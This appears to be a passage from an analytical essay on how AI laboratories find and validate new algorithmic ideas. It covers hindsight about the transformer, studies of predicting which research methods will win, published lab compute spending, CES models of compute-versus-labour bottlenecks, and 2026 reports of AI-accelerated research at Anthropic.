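The writer Gwern Branwen has proposed a tutorial called *You Could've Invented Transformers*. It would start with a model that counts short runs of words, then fix the model's faults one at a time. Counting fails on rare phrases, so the student represents words as lists of numbers, with similar words close together. A small neural network uses these lists to predict the next word. The network can only take in a few words at once, so the student slides pattern detectors along the text and spaces them out to cover more of it.

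Information still has to pass through many layers to cross a long sentence. The student therefore adds a layer that mixes all the positions at once with fixed weights, as in the MLP-Mixer design. The student then lets the weights depend on the words. If the layer calculates each weight from how relevant one word is to another, the result is attention. Adding word positions and several attention heads nearly completes the transformer.

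Each step looks natural, and the plan is excellent for teaching. Gwern says openly that the history is imaginary and that the real discovery took a huge amount of trial and error. One stepping stone, the MLP-Mixer, dates from 2021, four years after the transformer. The 2017 paper is famous for the step from word-dependent pattern detectors to attention, which Gwern calls the trickiest step and not an obvious one.

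The route also includes no wrong turns. Fischhoff compares this kind of reasoning to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where one might have got lost going forwards. If a researcher had three plausible moves at each of nine steps, there would be nearly 20,000 routes. Many might lead somewhere useful, but the researcher would have to use compute to find out which. Gwern adds that a student who finishes the tutorial would also not know that a large model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt. That ability did much to persuade people to build larger transformers.

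### Asking people to pick the winner beforehand

Hindsight would matter less if researchers could predict which methods will work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025; a different team from the Wen and Hall who tested optimizers) measured whether researchers can do this. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and wrote summaries without the results. The task was to say which method did better on most of the benchmarks, and each pair had at least three. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, so differences in settings or data were less likely to affect the comparison.

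They recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics. About two-thirds had published on their topic, and a typical judgment took them nine minutes. The majority vote of the five was right for 22 of 45 pairs (48.9 per cent), about the same as chance.

Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the score to 60 per cent, but this is survivor selection again. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing independently at random would score about 69 per cent on average. The experts' answers weren't fully independent, so the score to compare against is somewhat lower, but the 60 per cent is not evidence that some of them had special insight.

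A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues trained on 6,000 older pairs and connected to a search tool got 29 of the 45 right (64.4 per cent), only seven more than the experts. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4 per cent of the time. The full test of 1,585 pairs gives much stronger evidence. The system scored 77 per cent on it, while GPT-4.1 without the extra training scored about 52. The 45 pairs were thus harder than most for the system, and the experts might also have done better on the rest.

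A model may do well on such a test simply because it has read the answer. Wen and colleagues took several precautions:

- At least one method in each test pair came out after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's knowledge ends.
- The search tool returned only papers from before that date.
- Each pair went to the model twice, with the order reversed, and contradictory answers counted as wrong.
- In one check, they added the name of a famous laboratory to the description of the losing method, and the system was not fooled.

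The system did about equally well whether the newer or the older method won, which suggests it was not relying on another possible shortcut, betting on the newer one. That bet would often succeed because authors usually publish when their own idea wins. Some superficial features did influence the system's predictions. Across 289 such features that a language model suggested, such as a focus on a particular application, its average accuracy was 81 per cent when the feature pointed to the winner and 69 per cent when it pointed to the loser.

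The cleanest test used unpublished ideas, which rules out leaked results. In an earlier study, researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of 35 ideas for prompting language models, about half of them written by an AI. After dropping ties, Wen and colleagues had 33 comparisons between an idea and its baseline, and the system predicted 21 of them correctly, or 63.6 per cent. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8 per cent of the time.

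Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters chose correctly in 77.1 per cent of the test pairs. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, did so in 61.1 per cent without such training. A version of the small model that also explained its choices reached 71.4 per cent. Before training, the small model scored 30 per cent or less, which is worse than guessing, so it probably gave contradictory or unusable answers.

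This study protects less well against leaks. Mule and colleagues made sure that no idea appeared in both the training set and the test set, but they did not split the main test by date, so the models may have seen some of the results in their original training data. To address this, they made a separate test of 705 pairs from results published since 2024 in other fields, such as speech synthesis. The two members of a pair can also come from different papers, and one team may have tuned its method more or used a larger model than the other.

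### From two ideas to a thousand

A laboratory usually has to choose from a long list of rough ideas, most of which will fail, without knowing whether any will succeed. These tests instead compare two finished methods, one of which must win, and both studies left out ties or near-ties. The summaries also describe methods that somebody had already got working, including the details that made them work. Published pairs are harder to judge in one respect, because authors and reviewers have already thrown out many ideas that anyone could reject.

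Suppose, generously, that a judge is as accurate on raw ideas as on published pairs. The screening model had 1,000 ideas, 10 of them winners, and researchers could cut the list to 200 before testing any. If the judge's scores for winners and for other ideas follow bell curves of equal width, its accuracy on pairs determines how many winners stay on the shorter list.

| Chance of preferring a winner to another idea | Winners among the 200 kept | FLOP per winner found |
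|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin, and roughly the expert vote) | 2 | 1.35e23 |
| 64.4% (the trained system on the experts' pairs) | 3.7 | 7.7e22 |
| 77% (the trained system on all pairs) | 5.8 | 5.3e22 |
| 89% | 8 | 4.0e22 |

The last row shows the filter used in the screening model for researchers with good judgment. It requires more accuracy than anyone achieved in these studies. A judge who is right 77 per cent of the time would still cut the compute per winner by more than half, though four of the ten winners would never be tested. The prediction itself takes hardly any compute.

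The experts' near-chance result does not mean that research judgment is worthless, since they had only nine minutes and a written summary, and couldn't run anything. People who choose experiments for a living see their own failures every week and can question the person who proposed the idea. The models in both studies are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may need less training to do the task. Neither study covered the most important question for validation, which is whether a gain seen in a small model will last in a large one.

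### Big gains are easier to see

Some past winners were easy to spot, so hindsight can't fully explain why past winners look that way. Greenblatt raised this as a caveat to his own evidence. He wrote that the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention are unrepresentative because they made the list as large single advances. Large advances are probably easier to identify, so people find them earlier and with smaller runs. He also expects them to help over a wider range of model sizes.

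The arithmetic supports his view. Gundlach and colleagues found that, in tiny models, the transformer needed roughly one-eighth of the LSTM's compute. Under the scaling law with α = 0.05, an eightfold gain in compute efficiency lowers the reducible loss by about 10 per cent, ten times the shift assumed earlier for a slightly wrong learning rate. A researcher who had run that comparison in 2017 would have needed no hindsight to see that the transformer was better.

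The argument has two limits. First, the gain has to be large at the scale of the test, and a large gain at full scale doesn't guarantee that. The corrected advice on dividing compute between model and data, for example, made a large difference in big runs and almost none in small ones. Second, a large gain makes a result easy to read once the experiment is run, but it doesn't make the idea easy to choose from a thousand untested proposals.

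### Writing the forecast down first

People can misremember their own predictions, so memory is no substitute for a written record. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. If people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had, and if they believed it had not, they remembered giving it a lower one. A researcher who says "we knew from the small runs that it would work" may likewise be sincere but misremember.

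Fischhoff writes in his essay that warning people about hindsight bias has little effect. Arguing that things could have gone differently helps more, though not enough, and he suggests going back to documents from before the event. In machine learning, such a document would be a dated forecast that a team makes from its small runs before it starts the large ones. Tian and colleagues did nearly this when they predicted a more than sevenfold gain for a mixture-of-experts design and then trained the large models to check. But their forecast covered only one design, from a family already known to work.

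In a fuller test, the team would record the probability that each idea it is considering will beat the baseline at a stated larger size. It would then run large tests on the promising ideas and on a random sample of the rejected ones.

A simple way to score the forecasts is to square the difference between each probability and the result, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the idea works and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. The average score has to be compared with that of a forecaster who always gives the usual success rate. If 7.5 per cent of ideas succeed, forecasting 7.5 per cent every time gives an average score of about 0.07, which looks impressive but requires no knowledge of any particular idea.

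Such a test needs many more cases than the famous examples provide. Distinguishing a judge who is right 65 per cent of the time from one who guesses between two equally likely answers takes about 85 independent cases, with the usual 5 per cent threshold and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 1e22 FLOP for each large run, the test would use about 8.5e23 FLOP, slightly less than 1 per cent of a frontier run of 1e26. A laboratory that already runs comparisons of this size would need extra compute only to test rejected ideas, since writing down a forecast takes none.

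## What laboratories spend and what economic models infer

AI companies don't publish their forecasts or their failed tests, but a few have disclosed how much they pay for computing. In March 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu of Epoch AI used these disclosures to estimate what share of research and development (R&D) compute goes into final training runs, the ones that produce released models. The share was less than half at all three companies they examined.

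| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share in final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, come from the documents they filed before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The OpenAI figures are an earlier Epoch estimate. Denain and Wu had to calculate the cost of the two Chinese companies' final runs from the compute of each model:

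cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. They assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for ordinary training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. They also matched each company's spending to the models it released a quarter later, because a company pays for a model's research some months before release.

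MiniMax's share is the least certain because its video model Hailuo 02 may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2 per cent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research spending on those models.

At the middle of the assumed ranges, a dollar buys about 4e17 FLOP, so a first trial at 1e19 FLOP costs $25 and a large test at 1e22 FLOP costs $25,000. The screening model's full search, with a thousand ideas and 107 large tests, would cost about $2.7 million, and MiniMax's $109 million would pay for 40 such searches. But if each large test needs 1e24 FLOP, one search costs around $270 million, more than either Chinese company spent on all its R&D compute. A small company can therefore easily afford to try ideas, but whether it can afford to validate them depends on how large a test has to be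 to convince.

### What the rest of the money bought

The $4.5 billion includes more than OpenAI's spending on validation. Denain and Wu list experiments at various sizes, but also basic research, generating synthetic training data, and training models that are never released. Synthetic data is closer to an input for the final run than to a test. An unreleased model might be a failed validation or a success that the company kept private.

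The figures also measure money, and experiments waste more of it than final runs do because chips stand idle between experiments, jobs crash, and researchers stop to debug. If OpenAI's other work ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, those runs, which took 9.6 per cent of the spending, would account for 17.5 per cent of the operations.

Discovery can't explain much of the remainder if a first trial takes 1e19 FLOP. At $25 per trial, $4.5 billion would buy 180 million trials, far more than OpenAI's researchers could have thought up. Most of the money must have gone to larger experiments and the other items on the list, but nobody has published the proportions.

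### What a follower can skip

A company that already knows which ideas work should need much less compute. In the screening model, a rival that learned which eight ideas won and ran one large test of each would use 8e22 FLOP, about 7 per cent of the compute used in the original search.

Denain and Wu looked for this effect in the shares. A follower that skips much of the exploration should put a larger share of its R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and data from three companies with wide error ranges can't confirm the effect or rule it out. MiniMax may also have saved compute by training on a rival's answers, which copies what the rival's model can do without revealing how its makers built it. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude.

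Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that copying narrows the gap between laboratories only if it helps the follower more than the leader. A published method that halves training compute does so for everyone. But only later laboratories can avoid the failed experiments, because the leader has already run them.

Companies that adopt another lab's method still run their own tests, as DeepSeek did before adopting multi-token prediction. Knowing which method worked lets a company skip most of the search, but it still has to do the last part of validation, which depends on its own data, code and model size.

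### Testing at rising sizes

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sholto Douglas, now at Anthropic, described how laboratories choose among ideas. A team tries an idea at several sizes, plots the results and guesses whether the trend will continue. For some designs it continues very well, but Douglas warned that "things which can help at smaller scales can actually hurt at larger scales". He said that researchers have long lists of ideas and that the hard part is deciding which to pursue when they have poor information.

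Patel remarked that behind every smooth curve in a published report there must be many ideas that looked good in their first few runs before the gains went flat. Douglas, who has seen this survivor selection from inside a laboratory, agreed but did not say how many ideas had failed.

He also explained why teams keep training big models when small ones need far less compute. A team that does all its research at small sizes may keep finding efficiencies there while moving away from methods that work at scale. A large run therefore tests all the changes a team has adopted, including how they interact. By 2026 Anthropic had a team for this kind of work, Science of Scaling, led by Ted Moskovitz. Air Street Press describes the team's purpose as reducing uncertainty before the company uses the compute.

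### A formula for research output

How much would progress speed up if a laboratory had far more researchers, human or artificial, but no more chips? Economists often describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the researcher Tom Davidson, applies it to AI research:

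Y = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute and L is labour (earlier, L stood for loss). All three equal 1 today. The weight α determines how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits output however much there is of the other.

Keep K at 1 and let labour grow without limit. With a negative ρ, the term L^ρ shrinks to zero, which leaves

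Y = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights (α = 0.5) and ρ = −0.2, unlimited numbers of perfect researchers using today's chips could speed up progress by a factor of at most 0.5^(−5), or 32.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

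(At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^α·L^(1−α), known as Cobb–Douglas.)

Estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100. Epoch researchers used a value of about −0.4, from American manufacturing, to argue that limited compute would soon stop any self-reinforcing acceleration.

Davidson thinks this value is too pessimistic. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so nobody has tested the formula over a thousandfold change. Given time, firms also reorganise to make better use of whatever they have plenty of. The estimates also count workers without allowing for smarter ones. The median guess among eight AI researchers surveyed was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best in the company. The sample is small, but the mechanism is plausible,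 because researchers with better judgment would run fewer large tests of useless ideas.

Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He argues that the exact value hardly matters until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in his formula, the two ends of that range already give results that differ by a factor of three when labour has grown 1,000-fold.

### Counting operations or counting large tests

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the trade-off in AI laboratories instead of factories. They estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, the two can replace each other, and if it is below 1, each limits the other.

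They assumed that a laboratory chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for a given amount of research. In that case

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The data were 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over those years, and the laboratories bought so much more of it that σ came out at 2.58. At that value, when staff become twice as expensive relative to compute, a laboratory uses six times as much compute per employee. Researchers and chips look highly interchangeable.

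Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests that each use a fixed, substantial share of the compute of a frontier run:

E = x · K_res / K_tra

K_res is research compute and K_tra is the compute for training the laboratory's main models. The factor x allows for extrapolation from smaller tests, so x is 1,000 if a test at a thousandth of frontier size is as good as one at full size. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

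The result flips because the two versions price compute differently. An operation became cheaper every year, but a test at, say, 1 per cent of the frontier became more expensive, because frontier runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Laboratories put a growing share of their money into compute. One would expect this if compute was getting cheaper and could replace staff, as in the first version, or if it was getting more expensive and laboratories couldn't do without it, as in the second.

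Choosing between the two versions requires an assumption about whether the compute needed to validate an idea grows over time. If a convincing test takes a fixed number of operations, raw compute is the right input, and the same chips can validate as many ideas next year as this year. If validation has to grow with frontier training runs, each larger flagship model reduces the number of ideas the same chips can validate. Published papers fall between these cases, because compute per paper grew, but more slowly than compute per frontier run.

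If σ is above 1, AI systems that improve their own software could plausibly set off runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu find that this would happen only if improvements became easier to find as algorithms got better, and so much easier that human researchers alone would eventually produce runaway progress too. They consider this condition fairly implausible.

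### How little the second estimate rests on

Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it.

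If research compute is always a third of training compute, controlling for training compute removes all the variation in research compute and leaves only the relation between headcount and the relative price of staff. The estimate of −0.10 therefore contains no information about how many large experiments anyone ran. The equation explains 98 per cent of the variation partly because training compute appears on both sides.

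The ratio is also in doubt. Epoch estimates that, for the same company and year, everything outside the final runs cost more than nine times as much as those runs, rather than a third as much. The definitions probably differ, since "training" in The Information's figure may include much more than the final runs of released models. If a near-frontier experiment costs 1 per cent of the year's final runs, and the whole research budget goes on such experiments, the budget would cover 33 of them at a ratio of one third and about 940 on Epoch's figures. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't change σ, but a ratio that changed between 2014 and 2024 would.

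The factor x also drops out of the estimate, as long as it stays constant. But Greenblatt and Josephson disagree about something close to x. If AI researchers became better than people at extrapolating, x would rise, and the same chips would support more useful experiments. Past data on human laboratories can't rule this out.

### Did scarcer large tests slow progress?

Davidson has a historical argument against the near-frontier version. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If algorithmic progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed, but he sees no slowdown.

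This treats the whole world as one laboratory, but a single company's budget grew along with its models. Suppose a company used to spend $1 million on a flagship run and $500,000 on tests, each costing a thousandth as much as the flagship, or $1,000. It could run 500 tests. If it now spends $100 million on the flagship and keeps the same proportions, it can still run 500. Fewer companies can afford to work at the frontier, and they share less with one another, but each may be able to run as many large tests as before.

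The reply fails if flagship runs also took up a growing share of each company's chips. They may well have done so since 2015, when even a large run used only a small part of a big company's hardware. No public figures cover enough years to check this.

Davidson's premise is also less solid than it looks. Gundlach and colleagues found in their replays that much of the measured progress since 2012 comes from the transformer's advantage over older networks, which grew as compute increased. Measured efficiency could therefore have kept rising steadily while new ideas came more slowly. His other objection is stronger. If laboratories can extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of their compute, the number of tests near the frontier is the wrong thing to count.

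### A fivefold cut in compute

The formulas can also run in the other direction, with less compute and the same staff. Greenblatt has proposed a simple version in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports. By these exponents, cutting research compute to a fifth divides the pace of progress by 5^0.45, or about 2.1. The laboratory would work at roughly half speed.

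The CES formula with equal weights gives 42 per cent of the original speed at ρ = −0.2 and 33 per cent at ρ = −1. If compute and labour can't replace each other at all, the speed falls to 20 per cent. These results are much closer together than the ceilings for unlimited labour, so people who disagree sharply about an intelligence explosion may still roughly agree about the effect of a moderate cut.

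In the near-frontier version, a cut that applies equally to research and flagship runs changes neither the ratio K_res/K_tra nor the number of near-frontier experiments. Research on algorithms would continue at full speed, but for flagships a fifth the size. The cut would slow that research only if the laboratory took compute from it to keep its flagship as large as before.

### Why scale-dependence doesn't settle the matter

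Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms show that even if the biggest innovations gain value as compute grows, progress may or may not stall once compute stops growing.

The pessimistic argument starts from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. Training efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025, while compute was growing. If compute had stayed at 1e18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, with nearly all of the gain coming from the switch to the transformer. If the future resembles the past, progress on a fixed stock of chips should therefore be slower.

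But scale-dependence also weakens the reason to expect the future to resemble the past. Each increase in compute may make some ideas useful that were useless in smaller models, and researchers need time to explore them. A laboratory whose compute stopped growing at 1e32 FLOP might still have a large number of unexplored ideas, many of them useless at 1e27 FLOP. Nobody knows how productive those ideas would be, and the ideas researchers explored at 1e18 FLOP are a poor guide.

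The two sides describe shortages at different stages. On the pessimistic view, a laboratory with fixed compute runs out of ideas whose gains it can detect. On the optimistic view, it has plenty of these ideas but lacks the time and staff to try them, which AI researchers could supply.

### Faster research in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, where they reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

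Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR guesses AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

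How much more productive would researchers have to be for the whole company to move twice as fast? Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in two steps. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods, and training compute kept growing at its old rate. If g_c and g_a are the usual growth rates of compute and of methods, doubling the total requires methods to improve faster by a factor of

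2 + g_c/g_a

or 3 if the two normally contribute equally. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes. Then, if labour and experiment compute matter equally and compute is fixed, the labour needed is the square of that, 4 to 9 times as much. She puts today's figure nearer 10, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Staff at Anthropic informally report about 12.

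The CES formula gives similar figures for moderate values of ρ. To make methods improve two to three times faster, a laboratory would need 4.5 to 12 times the labour at ρ = −0.2 and 5 to 22 times at ρ = −0.4. At ρ = −1, no amount of labour would be enough. So if Anthropic's research compute had stayed fixed, the acceleration would be evidence against the strictest versions of the bottleneck, including Whitfill and Wu's second estimate taken literally.

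Research compute probably grew. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute, since each can now use more chips. In Greenblatt's version of the formula, if labour and research compute both grow by a factor k, progress also speeds up by k, and labour's share of the credit is 55 per cent. Applied to METR's 80 per cent, that gives 44 per cent for AI assistance and 36 per cent for the extra compute. Doubling the rate of progress would then require researchers' productivity to double, compared with a 3.5-fold increase if compute had stayed the same.

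METR's statement about training compute doesn't answer this, because experiments and final runs draw on different budgets. But METR and Tadepalli may be answering different questions. If Anthropic shifted chips to research only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI caused the whole acceleration, partly through the extra compute. Tadepalli's division is more useful for understanding what limits progress. It suggests that faster researchers also needed more experiments.

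In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. Under his exponents, such a gain would speed up software progress by a factor of 2.1 with no extra compute.

Researchers' remarks suggest that compute now limits their work. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another described people trying ten ideas at once to see which worked. These quotations are few and third-hand, but they describe a recognisable change. Writing the code for a first trial used to take a researcher days and now takes very little time. Discovery already took little compute, and now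 that it also takes little labour, more ideas reach the stage where someone has to decide which ones deserve a large test.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents affect the company's research, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimates. Working without human help in October, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An agent that monitors a training run overnight saves a person's time. It can also save compute by stopping a failing run early, but a run that has to finish takes as many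 operations as before.

None of these figures separates discovery from validation. Benchmark scores describe finished models, which improve when a laboratory finds more ideas, tests them better or adopts them sooner. The number of experiments at each size, and the share of ideas that pass testing at each size, would come closer to separating the two. Anthropic now proposes that laboratories report how they allocate their compute, which would provide some of this information. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.
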